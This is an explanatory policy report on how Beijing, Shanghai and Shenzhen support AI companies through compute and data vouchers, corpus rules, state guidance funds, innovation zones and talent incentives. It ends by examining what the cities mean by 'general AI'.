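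Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen have more AI companies than other Chinese cities, so their computing centres may well be busier than average. But they also show signs of mismatch. In *产业数字服务优秀案例汇编* (2024), a collection of company case studies, the operator of the Beijing Digital Economy Computing Center describes pooling several makes of chip so that domestic compute "gets used". The operator would probably not advertise this if domestic chips were already in high demand.

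The programs face a shortage and a surplus of computing power at once. Developers want large clusters of fast chips that run familiar software, but some of the available capacity is in small centres or on chips that few engineers know how to use. Vouchers work best on the surplus, because half-price rent can persuade a company to try a machine that would otherwise be idle. Where good chips are scarce, the subsidy may mostly raise prices, because companies have more money to bid for the same machines.

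According to CAICT, the smaller centres are suited to fine-tuning and to running finished models (inference). Shenzhen's training vouchers cover fine-tuning, but they cover only the inference a developer needs to test its own model. The city has separate model vouchers for everyday use, with 100 million yuan a year for the cost of applying models. That is a fifth of what it set aside for developing and training them.

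## How do the cities supply training data?

In 2023, Beijing's officials identified the shortage of compute and the poor supply of high-quality data as key constraints on large models, Heide found. Data gets much less money than models, however. Shenzhen set aside 50 million yuan a year to promote the sharing, opening and trading of data, a tenth of what it budgeted for developing and training models, according to Qin.

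### Why good Chinese data is scarce

Lin Tao, a political scientist, writes in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究* (2025), an article in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' journal, that China has too little training data, and that what it has is too poor in quality and too scattered. Lin argues that this is partly because data made for one purpose rarely suits another. When some Chinese self-driving companies switched to a new kind of model, they could use only about 2% of the road data they had collected. Developers of reasoning models similarly need worked solutions that show each step, but few people had written these down before. Some American research databases have also begun to restrict access from China.

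The kind of training data in short supply has changed since 2023, when Beijing promised to build Chinese-language corpora for the first stage of training. *上海如何破解算力、语料、场景三大堵点，构筑世界级AI产业集群* (2026), a September commentary in the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, described ordinary internet data as plentiful but found gaps in data on manufacturing, medicine, rail and weather.

The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *高质量数据集需求清单* (2026) lists 80 datasets in demand. Seventeen are for manufacturing, 13 for medicine and 12 for robots and world models. The requested datasets include recordings of people steering robot arms by remote control, head scans with the radiologists' reports, and measurements from a fusion experiment. Only one entry is for "general text", but others are for school mathematics problems with full answers and chatbot conversations that include the model's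 reasoning, so developers of general models still want some kinds of text.

The national government has reached a similar view and issued a plan for industrial datasets in June 2026. CSET calls data a growing bottleneck, particularly for AI that interacts with the physical world, in the introduction to its translation of the draft, *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026).

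### Where the data comes from

Beijing began with a "data partnership" of organisations that already held data. Its nine initial members included the Beijing Big Data Centre, a city body. Heide reported that the city would also explore opening more of its own records to model developers. Partners could hope for a share of the business in return for their data, since the city promises in its measures (English version from Beijing Municipal Government) to explore commercial cooperation based on "data contributions and model applications".

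Chinese cities increasingly use "authorised operation" for sensitive public records. The government licenses an operator to process the records and sell products made from them, instead of publishing the originals. Beijing plans to expand this in 2026 and to add new datasets for research, healthcare and education, according to GMT8 Press' *Supporting the training and application of large-scale artificial intelligence models* (2026). Lin objects that every locality sets its own prices and rules, which he compares to an expressway with many independently run toll booths. A company that wants medical records from ten cities may have to negotiate with each one.

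In the city's 2023 measures, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization promised to form a corpus alliance of data holders, protect their intellectual property with tools such as blockchain records, and reward them according to their contributions.

The city also has a state-backed training data company, Kupasi (库帕思), founded in March 2024. Xinmin Weekly called it China's first AI corpus company. By early 2025, according to its chief executive, Huang Haiqing, Kupasi had finished "260T" of corpora, presumably terabytes, in one general collection and several industry-specific ones. It was also preparing synthetic data, which AI models generate from real examples, and promised 300 scarce datasets within three years.

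Most of Kupasi's 260 terabytes is probably images, audio and video, which take up far more space than text. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so 260 terabytes of plain text would be about 87 trillion characters. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and a token of Chinese is often only one or two characters. Kupasi would therefore have had several times as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, which is unlikely for a company less than a year old.

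Kupasi has since looked for business outside Shanghai. In November 2026 it signed an agreement with the property group Greenland and a district government in Jinan, Shandong province, covering corpus services and finding tenants for business premises, according to Eastmoney's *绿地集团、库帕思科技与济南市槐荫区人民政府达成三方战略合作* (2026).

The most valuable data is still hard to collect. The Paper's commentary describes state-owned companies, hospitals and research institutes that withhold theirs because the rules on sharing are vague, managers fear blame if something goes wrong, and sharing brings little reward. In August 2026 Shanghai planned a public platform for industrial corpora, with one basic collection and five specialist ones, and said it would explore a points system for sharing the benefits, according to Securities Times' *上海：打造工业语料公共服务平台* (2026).

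In October 2026, a library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched a scientific corpus alliance in Beijing with 50 founding members and 42 technical standards. Lu Fangjun, an academy official, acknowledged at the time that valuable scientific resources were still scattered and that licensing arrangements needed work, according to Guangming Daily's *大模型要“读懂”科学需要怎样的科技语料？* (2026).

### What may enter a corpus

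Developers remove duplicates, errors, advertising and private details from raw data before training. In China they must also screen it for forbidden content. Beijing's 2023 measures supported research on tools for both tasks.

The detailed rules are in a national standard that took effect in November 2025, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or a data supplier, a developer must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer may not use the source. After collection, the developer samples the data again, with the same limit, and then filters everything that remains. The banned information covers 29 kinds of risk, including incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and copyright infringement.

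Suppose a developer samples 1,000 pages from a web forum. If 40 break the rules, the developer may collect the forum and filter out the bad pages. If 60 do, the developer cannot use any of the forum, including the 94% of pages that were acceptable. The rule therefore favours already censored sources, such as state media, textbooks and government documents, over places where people argue freely.

Developers who need foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. "Foreign" here means from outside mainland China, so it includes Chinese-language writing from Taiwan and Hong Kong.

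Developers who buy training data need a valid contract, and they must reject any supplier who cannot vouch for the data's source, quality and safety with supporting documents. This gives official corpora an advantage largely unrelated to their content, because a city-backed supplier can provide the documents and a small company that scraped the same pages probably cannot.

The standard is formally only recommended, but it supports the filing of AI services with regulators, so a developer who ignores it takes a risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax all helped draft it. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard and replacing their models so quickly. Lin instead favors lighter rules on what goes into a model and closer supervision of its output and how companies use it.

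### Who labels it

Much specialised data is useless until people label it, for example by outlining a tumour on a scan or marking the moment when a robot's hand closes. Ordinary crowdsourcing works well for naming objects in photographs, but labelling medical data may require doctors. Beijing's 2023 measures included a crowdsourcing platform for detailed labelling, with rewards to attract professionals.

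The national standard makes open crowdsourcing harder. Developers must train and test labellers before giving them work, so a platform can still recruit widely but cannot simply post tasks for anyone to take. The person who checks a task cannot be the one who did it. Developers must relabel a batch of ordinary labelled data if a check finds it inaccurate, and discard it if the check finds forbidden content. Zhongguancun's 2025 draft measures would pay up to 100 million yuan towards a base for high-end labelling.

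Beijing also planned "data training bases" in a pilot zone where it tests new rules for data. The zone opened in November 2023 with 68 square kilometres, 18 industrial parks and 45,700 businesses, according to China Daily's *Beijing builds data infrastructure pilot zone* (2023). Only a little over 30 of those businesses were major data companies.

Companies can open their datasets to others through the zone's training base. Under *数据“首开放”奖励申报说明* (2025), a Beijing application guide, a company that did so for the first time could win up to 500,000 yuan, depending on the data's size, quality, use and update frequency. That might persuade a company to release data it no longer needs, but probably not data that gives it an edge over competitors.

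### Licences and exchanges

Copyright makes buying data harder. Chinese law generally requires permission to use copyrighted works, and Lin notes that none of its 13 exceptions clearly covers training AI models. In 2024 the academic database CNKI accused Metaso, an AI search company, of infringing its copyright. Metaso replied that it used only bibliographic details and abstracts, but it stopped including CNKI's material. The dispute was about search, not training, and ended without a ruling that could have guided model developers.

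Data exchanges are supposed to make such deals safer. A supplier registers a dataset, the exchange checks that the supplier may sell it, and a buyer can find it and sign a contract. Shanghai's exchange opened in November 2021 and appeared to be the first in China with significant amounts of non-state data, according to Sixth Tone's *Companies in Shanghai Take First Steps to Trade Data Like Stocks* (2021). The city's 2023 measures added a section for corpora.

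In July 2023, within weeks of Beijing issuing its general AI measures, the city's data exchange signed an agreement with two research institutes to trade a dataset for training large models. One of the institutes, BJAST, also registered seven datasets of its own, including government texts, science headlines and material on small-molecule drugs (BJAST, 2023).

By the end of 2024, the Beijing exchange had recorded nearly 10 billion yuan of trades since its founding and registered over 3,000 data products, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing International Data Exchange Records Nearly CNY 10 Billion in Registered Transactions* (2025). About 300 of its datasets were classed as high-quality, and more than 100 organisations had taken part in trading them. The 10 billion yuan covers all kinds of data, so AI developers may account for only a small part of it.

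According to Lin, companies avoid the exchanges because compliance checks are slow and one exchange refuses any trade without a specified use for the data. Some exchanges also require sellers to store data with them in advance, which sellers dislike because a buyer or the exchange itself could copy a dataset at almost no cost. Lin adds that when the profits look good, companies will produce and trade data whose legal status is unclear. In February 2026, national regulators issued guidelines to bring data traders and AI companies closer together (Cheng, 2026, *China to boost AI-focused data trading*).

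### What a corpus voucher is worth

Shanghai's corpus vouchers lower the price buyers pay for training data. The city allocated 100 million yuan to them in July 2025. The 2025 measures set the subsidy at up to 30% of an approved contract, with a limit of 5 million yuan. As with compute vouchers, the seller must have no ownership ties to the buyer.

*关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, explains how companies claim subsidies for buying data. Suppose a Shanghai company buys a collection of CT scans for 10.6 million yuan, including 0.6 million of value-added tax. It pays the seller, signs a form accepting the data and hires an accountant to audit the purchase. It also pledges that its use of the data will not endanger national security and that the data meets an industry standard for building corpora. The company then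 applies in one of four rounds a year, and district officials check the documents first. For most larger companies, the city bases the subsidy on the price before tax, so a company that spent 10 million yuan before tax gets back at most 3 million.

The limit takes effect at about 16.7 million yuan (5 million ÷ 0.3). On a 20 million yuan purchase, the company would still receive only 5 million, or 25%. Two Beijing districts have proposed their own terms, one of which pays the seller instead:

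| Scheme | Who gets the money | Highest rate | Cap | Subsidy on a 10m yuan purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, standard | Buyer | 30% | 5m yuan | 3m yuan |
| Shanghai, company in an AI cluster | Buyer | 100% | 1m yuan | 1m yuan |
| Zhongguancun draft | Seller | 30% | 3m yuan | 3m yuan |
| Beijing sub-centre draft | Buyer | 10% | 1m yuan a year | 1m yuan |

The sub-centre's draft would subsidize only data bought through an approved trading platform, and the 10% subsidy may not make up for the trouble of using one.

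Shanghai's 100 million yuan would support about 333 million yuan of purchases at the full subsidy rate, or twenty buyers who each receive the maximum. The Paper's commentary reports that the city is issuing a combined 1 billion yuan a year in compute, model and corpus vouchers from 2026, but does not give the corpus share. The commentary also argues against simply increasing the subsidies. A voucher makes data cheaper only if someone is willing to sell it, and a hospital that fears liability may refuse at any price. Paying sellers, as Zhongguancun proposed, gives data owners a reason to prepare their data but does not remove their legal risk.

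### Whether leading developers depend on it

There is little public evidence that China's leading developers depend on the city platforms. The developers rarely disclose where their data comes from, and the Beijing exchange's totals don't show how much of its trade is with them. A general model needs trillions of tokens, which developers can gather mostly from the web, open datasets and their own products. Large internet companies also have their users' data, although the national standard requires them to get users' authorisation before training on what those users type.

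The platforms probably matter more to companies that adapt an existing model for a hospital, a factory or a railway. Those companies need much less data, but they cannot download it, and they may have to show a cautious customer where it came from.

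## How do funds and innovation zones direct money to AI companies?

Compute and data subsidies cover only part of a company's costs. Most start-ups raise the rest by selling shares, and the three cities buy many of those shares through government guidance funds (政府引导基金). The cities also support young companies through innovation zones, which offer cheap offices and introductions to investors and customers.

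### How a guidance fund works

The city usually starts with a "mother fund", run by a state-owned investment company. The mother fund buys stakes in smaller sub-funds. Each sub-fund has a professional manager, who raises the rest of the money from other investors and chooses which companies to back. If a company lists on a stock exchange or finds a buyer, the sub-fund sells its shares and divides the proceeds among its investors, including the city. If the company fails, all the investors lose what they put into it.

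Shanghai has three of these mother funds, for AI, chips and biomedicine. They invited applications in July 2025, received 53 and announced 17 new sub-funds in January 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). Six of the sub-funds are for AI. The AI mother fund plans to put about 1.57 billion yuan into these six, which total about 9.1 billion yuan, and other investors supply the rest.

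Officials call the money from other investors "social capital" (社会资本), which sounds private but often includes state money. *Shanghai's IC, AI, and Biomedicine Funds Drive Five-Fold Financing Boost* (Jin, 2025) reported that Shanghai's first sub-funds drew both public and private capital. An embodied intelligence fund set up by the city and Pudong district had raised 560 million yuan of a planned 1 billion by April 2025. Its anchor investors were the city's state-owned mother fund, Pudong's venture capital company and the state-owned Zhangjiang Group, according to a newsletter from Shanghai's state assets commission.

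Cities have usually required sub-funds to invest a minimum amount locally. Suppose a city puts 200 million yuan into a 1 billion yuan sub-fund and requires local investments of 1.5 times its contribution. The manager must invest 300 million yuan in local companies and can invest the other 700 million anywhere. A manager who can't find enough good local companies may press a company from another city to open a local branch.

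In January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to set up investment funds to attract companies, and encouraged them to reduce or drop local investment requirements. Two months later, the Shenzhen Municipal Government promised in *深圳市促进风投创投高质量发展行动方案（2025－2026）* (2025) to ease its own requirements. For funds that back the youngest companies, it would explore dropping the deadlines and minimum amounts for local investment.

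Managers of state money also have reason to avoid risky start-ups, since they may be blamed for losing public assets. Shenzhen's plan promises clearer rules on excusing losses. Shanghai has already defined five situations in which managers can escape liability, according to Wallstreetcn's *Behind this wave of AI companies going public* (2026), a repost of an article from the city's state-run Shangguan News.

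### How much of Shenzhen's 100 billion yuan was real?

The 100 billion yuan group of AI funds that Shenzhen announced in May 2023 is not a government budget. The city planned to spend only 26.5 billion yuan on all support for industry in 2024, according to Shenzhen Finance Bureau's *关于深圳市2023年预算执行情况和2024年预算草案的报告* (2024). If public money made up 17% to 21% of the group, as in Shanghai's latest AI sub-funds and its latest round as a whole, that would be 17 to 21 billion yuan, spread over many years.

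It is also unclear how much of the money was new. The wording that Yang and colleagues reported, 统筹设立, means roughly "coordinate the establishment of", so the total could include funds that already existed. In January 2024, eight months after the announcement, the finance bureau was still reorganising the city's guidance funds. Its report listed setting up funds for Shenzhen's priority industries as a task for the coming year and did not mention the AI group.

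In October 2024, Shenzhen's Longgang District planned an AI fund of about 1 billion yuan to carry out the city's 2023 plan. Longgang District Government's *Longgang District launches a 1-billion-yuan fund for the AI industrial development* (2024) calls it Shenzhen's first on such a scale, which suggests that the city had not already set up much larger AI funds.

In February 2025, Shenzhen promised a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, according to Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025). In March, it planned a state-owned fund of at least 50 billion yuan for several advanced technologies, according to He's *Shenzhen to Set Up USD6.9 Billion State-Backed Fund to Boost AI, Robotics* (2025). The venture capital plan, issued the same month, called for funds worth a trillion yuan across the city's priority industries by the end of 2026. It also encouraged insurers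 and asset managers to create another group of funds on the scale of 100 billion yuan, with AI among its fields. These totals may overlap, so adding them could count the same money several times.

An AI and robotics fund of 1.55 billion yuan had appeared in company records by October 2025, with the city's guidance fund company among its backers, according to TechNode's *Shenzhen establishes RMB 1.55 billion artificial intelligence and robotics industry fund* (2025). If this was the first part of the 10 billion yuan fund, it was less than a sixth of the promised amount. This fund and Longgang's planned fund total about 2.6 billion yuan, under 3% of the 100 billion. The true total is probably higher, because Shenzhen's general technology funds also invest in AI. But the city does not appear to have published how much the group raised or invested, and registered capital may sit unspent for years.

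### What Beijing and Shanghai bought

In April 2024, an official of Beijing's development and reform commission promised more than 100 billion yuan over five years, according to TMTPost's *Beijing Pours Money Into Building Global Innovation Hub* (2024). Ten months later, the city launched a fund of up to 100 billion yuan for AI and robotics, which could run for 15 years, according to Yicai's *Beijing to Invest up to USD13.7 Billion in AI and Robotics Startups*. The two sums may well overlap.

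Even if the fund reaches its full size, it would provide an average of less than 7 billion yuan a year over 15 years. Beijing's AI industry raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). City money can therefore supply only a small part of the industry's financing, though it could still matter a great deal to a start-up that private investors have turned down.

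One of Beijing's investment vehicles is the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. StartupIntros' investment database entry, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund*, lists it among the backers of Shengshu, a developer of video-generation models, in an $86.4 million round in February 2026. State money can also reach start-ups through a model developer. Jiang's *Zhipu, one of China's 'AI Tigers', raises US$210 million* reports that Zhipu, one of Beijing's leading developers, raised a 1.5 billion yuan venture fund from its own resources and state-backed investors.

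Shanghai launched three mother funds in July 2024 with a combined target of about 100 billion yuan, and by January 2026 they had invested about 41 billion. Some of that money may still be in sub-funds that haven't found suitable companies. For AI, Wallstreetcn reports 22 sub-funds with a total size of 34.6 billion yuan and 7 billion in approved investments by the mother fund's manager. Shanghai also has a fund for large language models, which began with 1 billion yuan (Jin, 2024, *Shanghai Sets Up Embodied Intelligence, LLM Funds With USD140.8 Million Each*).

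The best-known company in the portfolio is MiniMax, a Shanghai developer of large models that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. A fund under Shanghai International, a city-owned investment group, agreed to invest in November 2023, when other investors were becoming cautious. The fund's deputy director recalled that it decided to invest after seeing MiniMax's engineers still adjusting their model late at night. The fund then introduced MiniMax to other state investors, two of which led later funding rounds. Shanghai's state investors also backed StepFun, another large-model developer, and the AI mother fund's first direct investment was in the chip designer Biren.

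A state investor can also help a company find customers, for example by introducing it to state-owned banks or placing its chips in a public computing centre. This help may be worth more than the investment. It also makes the fund's choices harder to judge, because a company may succeed partly because the city is a shareholder. Wallstreetcn's article praises the companies that reached the stock market but doesn't examine the investments that failed.

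### Vouchers for using other companies' models

Shanghai's model vouchers help companies pay to use AI models from third parties. The city's 2025 measures allocate 300 million yuan to the vouchers, and the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization pays up to 50% of a contract, with a limit of 5 million yuan. A company can claim for calling a model over the internet or for installing one on its own machines. Under the commission's 2026 notice, the cloud platform that runs the model must have no ownership ties to the customer. The city has also started calling the subsidy a "token voucher", after the units in which developers charge for use.

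Shenzhen's terms are less generous. Under rules that the Shenzhen Industry and Information Technology Bureau revised in April 2026, a voucher covers up to 30% of the cost. The normal limit is 1 million yuan per company a year, and the bureau can raise it to 2 million. The customer pays first and receives the subsidy later, whereas under the city's training vouchers the supplier waits for it. The bureau also halved the minimum spend to 500,000 yuan and dropped an expert review, so smaller companies should find it easier to apply.

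| Scheme | Highest rate | Cap per company | Subsidy on a 1m yuan bill | Subsidy on a 10m yuan bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, standard | 50% | 5m yuan | 500,000 yuan | 5m yuan |
| Shanghai, company in an AI cluster | 100% | 1m yuan | 1m yuan | 1m yuan |
| Zhongguancun draft | 50% | 5m yuan a year | 500,000 yuan | 5m yuan |
| Shenzhen, normal limit | 30% | 1m yuan a year | 300,000 yuan | 1m yuan |
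| Shenzhen, higher limit | 30% | 2m yuan a year | 300,000 yuan | 2m yuan |

At the full rate, Shanghai's 300 million yuan would support 600 million yuan of purchases. Shenzhen's 100 million yuan a year for applying models would support about 333 million yuan of purchases a year if all of it went to vouchers.

The subsidy rates do not depend on how capable the model is. A factory that uses a small, cheap model to sort customer complaints gets the same percentage as a laboratory that uses the best model available. Shenzhen's only requirement for the model is that it has completed its national filing, which in practice favours Chinese models over foreign ones. The city also gives priority to projects, rather than models, that have won provincial or national AI awards.

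Vouchers for customers can help developers indirectly, because customers may buy more when the price falls and developers can spend the income on research. The effect is probably modest, because some companies would have bought the service anyway. Shenzhen also allows claims for services going back to December 2024, so part of the money goes to past purchases. The cities have other subsidies for building stronger models, such as compute vouchers and research grants. Shenzhen offers up to 300 million yuan a year for advanced AI research and key technologies, according to Qin, and Shanghai's 2025 measures offer new research institutes up to 500 million yuan each over three to five years.

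### Inside Mosu Space

Shanghai's best-known innovation zone is Mosu Space (模速空间) in Xuhui district. Its official English name is the Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center, and it began in the West Bund Media Port, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai's AI large-model incubator thrives with new approaches* (2025). Builders started work in August 2023 and finished the first offices in under 40 days. Shanghai Large Model Ecosystem Development Company operates the zone.

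A company applies for a place in the zone with a project, which the operator reviews. Du (2026) describes how Ji Pan, a former Tencent employee, got a place for a start-up that builds 3D models. The office was already equipped, so the team needed to bring little more than computers and monitors. Tenants also get subsidised computing power, shared training data, and help with recruitment, finance and finding customers. In February 2025 the zone launched a compute marketplace with the chip-software company Infinigence and the state-owned electronics group INESA. Gao and Sun (2025) reported that the marketplace combined compute subsidies with ready-to-use offices, and that just over ten companies joined at launch.

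Ji still had to search for investors despite the zone's support. At the hardest point, Ji was living in Beijing and meeting four or five of them a day, before securing a first investment of more than 10 million yuan. The building is not only for developers of large models. Du describes two other tenants, one applying AI to chemistry and the other running a one-person media company.

Infinigence, the zone's preferred example of success, had seven employees when it moved in and more than 200 two years later. According to Fan's *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence*, its chief executive, Xia Lixue, gave more credit to nearby suppliers, engineers and computing power than to individual subsidies. This explanation is plausible, but demand for AI computing was growing quickly everywhere, and a zone that reviews its applicants will tend to pick companies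 that would have done well elsewhere.

Counts of the tenants vary:

- In 2024, the Shanghai Municipal Science and Technology Commission reported nearly 100 start-ups in the zone and more than 200 large-model companies around it.
- By May 2025, there were over 100 tenants, and nearly 400 large-model companies in Xuhui as a whole, according to China Securities Journal (2025).
- By April 2026, the zone had more than 300 large-model companies and the surrounding area had over 1,700 AI companies, according to Chongqing Shangbao (2026).
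- Fan gives more than 500 companies for the zone itself.

Part of the difference probably comes from how each source defines Mosu Space. After the original site filled up, the zone opened ten more across Xuhui in June 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai's foundation model hub expands to meet demand* (2025). The district also planned to pay rent subsidies on similar terms to suitable AI companies in other buildings. Mosu Space is therefore now partly a brand and a set of benefits that a company can have without moving into the original building.

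The zone's manager also credited it with helping to bring 43 officially filed models to Xuhui, about 61% of Shanghai's total in May 2025. Some of the developers were already in the district when the zone opened, including SenseTime, which had been an established AI company there for years.

### How the other zones differ

Across the river in Pudong, the Moli Community (模力社区, "model power community") opened in August 2024 and focuses on chips, hardware and robots. In September 2025 the city linked several AI parks there into the Zhangjiang AI Innovation Town, with a target of attracting 1,000 more companies in three years, according to Fan. In 2026 the town's operating company can claim the city's vouchers on its tenants' behalf, which saves small start-ups much of the paperwork.

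Universities are the main attraction of Beijing's Haidian district. *Dense ecosystem sees Beijing emerge as China's AI capital* (Cheng, 2026) describes the Beijing AI Genesis Community, which occupies a converted office building in Wudaokou, close to several of the best universities. Students, founders and investors meet there at events and over coffee. In the draft measures for Zhongguancun Science City, the Beijing Municipal Government proposed paying incubator operators up to 20 million yuan based on their results, which would give them a reason to care what happens to tenants after they move in.

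The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, in the southeast of the city, is a manufacturing district with a humanoid robot centre. Huanqiu reports that the district's plan for 2026 and 2027 treats it as an "all-area AI city", with AI used throughout its factories and public services. The approach is closer to district development than to an incubator like Mosu Space.

Qianhai, in Shenzhen, relies more on rent subsidies and tax cuts. The Qianhai Authority pays AI companies in designated office buildings 60 yuan per square metre a month for three years, capped at half of their actual rent and at 3 million yuan a year. A company renting 500 square metres at 150 yuan would pay 900,000 yuan a year and get 360,000 back. Companies that qualify also pay 15% tax on profits instead of the usual 25%, which saves 1 million yuan for a company with a taxable profit of 10 million. The lower rate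 helps established companies most, since a start-up that loses money has no profit to tax.

| Zone | Main focus | Notable terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosu Space, Shanghai | Large models and their uses | Furnished offices, subsidised compute, shared services | Du; China Securities Journal |
| Moli Community and Zhangjiang AI town, Shanghai | Chips, hardware and robots | In the AI town: free offices, housing for staff, vouchers | Fan |
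| Zhongguancun Science City, Beijing | Research and new companies | Proposed: incubator grants and half of model bills | Beijing Municipal Government |
| Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area | Factories, robots and city services | AI plan for the whole district | Huanqiu |
| Qianhai, Shenzhen | AI in finance, logistics and manufacturing | Up to half of rent and a 15% profit tax | Qianhai Authority |

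Several zones also promise lighter supervision, which matters more for testing self-driving cars or new services than for training a model.

### Competing for people and companies

The cities compete for skilled workers partly with cash. Shanghai's 2025 measures offer staff at strong AI companies awards of up to 300,000 yuan and help with rent. The Zhongguancun draft proposed up to 1 million yuan for key staff. The Qianhai authority refunds eligible specialists from abroad any income tax above 15% of their taxable income. On a taxable income of 1 million yuan, normal Chinese tax is about 268,000 yuan, so a specialist would get back about 118,000 yuan.

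Residence permits may matter more to Chinese engineers with families. Household registration (户口, *hukou*) affects access to state schools and other services, and Beijing and Shanghai restrict it tightly. Shanghai's 2025 AI measures, the Zhongguancun draft and Qianhai's measures do not promise registration, although the Zhongguancun draft mentions unspecified "related support". AI workers generally have to apply through the cities' ordinary schemes for skilled migrants.

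Districts in the same city compete too. In Shenzhen, Nanshan district opened Model Camp, an incubator for large models, in 2024, according to Shenzhen Daily's *AI ecosystem taking shape in Nanshan* (2024). Neighbouring Bao'an recruits AI companies by offering places to try out their products, links to large manufacturers and investment, according to Bao'an District Government (2025). Qianhai overlaps with both districts, but the Qianhai Authority forbids companies from claiming the same kind of support twice, such as two rent subsidies for the same office. It also limits each company to 30 million yuan a year from its AI measures.

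This rivalry gives companies bargaining power that they can use without moving. In March 2025, Beijing's Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included companies backed by the Hangzhou government, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI startup Zhipu secures over $140 million in new strategic funding* (2025). Local leaders also have political reasons to build their own zones. On a tour of Shanghai in April 2025, Xi Jinping urged the city to use its experience with large-model companies to set an example for other regions in AI, according to Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026). Chongqing, in western China, now measures its own AI park against Mosu Space. Beijing's July 2026 measures on AI agents require each city district to choose one priority, which may stop some districts from pursuing the same companies.

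## What do the cities mean by general AI, and do they expect AGI?

The Beijing Municipal Government's English title for its May 2023 measures uses the term "Artificial General Intelligence". CSET's translators used "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" when the same title appeared a year later in the AI+ plan from the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform. The first translation suggests that Beijing set out to build machines as capable as people, while the second suggests it had chatbots in mind.

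The stronger translation has spread. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, uses it in the title of its entry *Measures for Promoting Innovation and Development of Artificial General Intelligence in Beijing* (2023), and the entry's machine-generated summary mentions "AGI sector growth". Anyone who searches in English for governments with an AGI policy will therefore find Beijing, whether or not its officials meant AGI.

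### One term, several meanings

AGI usually means AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. "General-purpose AI" is a looser term for systems with many uses, and the European Union's AI Act applies it to models already on the market. Chinese writers use 通用人工智能 for both. The first two characters, 通用, are an everyday adjective for things in general use, and officials also use them in 通用大模型 ("general large models") to distinguish these models from those for a single industry.

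China has an official definition of general AI, but it doesn't settle what the cities mean by the term. The state-run *Economic Daily*, which explains the Party's economic policies, drew on the Politburo's 2023 statement to write it. Heide translates the definition as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". It sets no threshold for these qualities and makes no comparison with people. The chatbots of 2023 were already fairly universal and, by some standards, creative, but they had little autonomy and did not keep learning after release. By this definition they were partway to general AI, which suits a government that wants to support both today's models and whatever comes next.

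Chinese researchers don't agree on the meaning either. Li Deyi's *新一代人工智能十问* ("Ten Questions on New-Generation AI") describes general AI as able to solve intellectual problems in different situations, keep learning and growing, and perhaps become superhuman in one or more fields. Li, of the Academy of Military Science, presents this as a basic consensus, then asks in the second question whether general intelligence has to be strong intelligence. In *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The Complex Faces of General AI"), the philosopher Liu Yongmou finds no consistent definition or standard of measurement in technical writing on the subject. Liu says promoters have exaggerated general AI, which has helped the industry but also caused problems, and advises policymakers to examine such claims carefully.

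Analysts in Beijing and Washington differ just as much over what "general AI" means. CCID (2025), a report from a research institute under China's industry ministry, measures the "general AI industry" by the market for large language models. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), published by CSET, uses "general artificial intelligence" for computers that match or exceed people at most or all tasks. CSET's translators prefer the looser sense.

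### What the 2023 measures describe

The uses described in the city documents show what the cities mean by general AI better than the term itself does. Beijing's officials promised to apply general AI in six fields, which implies that they meant technology that already exists. In government services, it was to answer questions about policy and speed up responses to complaints. In medicine, it would direct patients to the right service and help doctors with diagnosis. Banks would use it for risk control, investment advice and customer support.

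These measures would mean almost the same thing if "large models" replaced "general AI". In the last of the six, on city management, officials did write "large models", which they proposed using in the "urban brain", a system that brings together data on how the city is running. The measure on self-driving cars covers combining data from different sensors and sharing road data, so it hardly needs general AI in either sense.

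In Measure 11, by contrast, general AI is something for researchers to work towards. The measure covers the basic theory of general AI and new paths to it, which officials would not need if the term meant the systems they were already putting into hospitals. The first article of the 2023 measures from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization similarly supports research on the basic theory of general AI, and on the next generation of model architectures and training methods.

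Beijing's draft plan set a goal of achieving an early form of general AI by 2025. How bold that was depends on what the term means. It was an extraordinary forecast for a city government to make in 2023 if the term is used in the strong sense, but a fairly safe one in the weak sense, because ChatGPT was already out. The Beijing Municipal Government's official English version of the issued plan has 2025 goals for replacing imported products, building industrial clusters and finding new applications, but none for general AI. That version is heavily shortened, so the omission is only weak evidence that the issued plan dropped the goal.

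### What the cities fund in the stronger sense

Beijing began supporting research on general intelligence well before ChatGPT. In September 2020 Zhu Songchun, a computer vision specialist, returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The city and two national ministries backed it. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes BIGAI's task as basic research towards "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is close to AGI in the strong sense.

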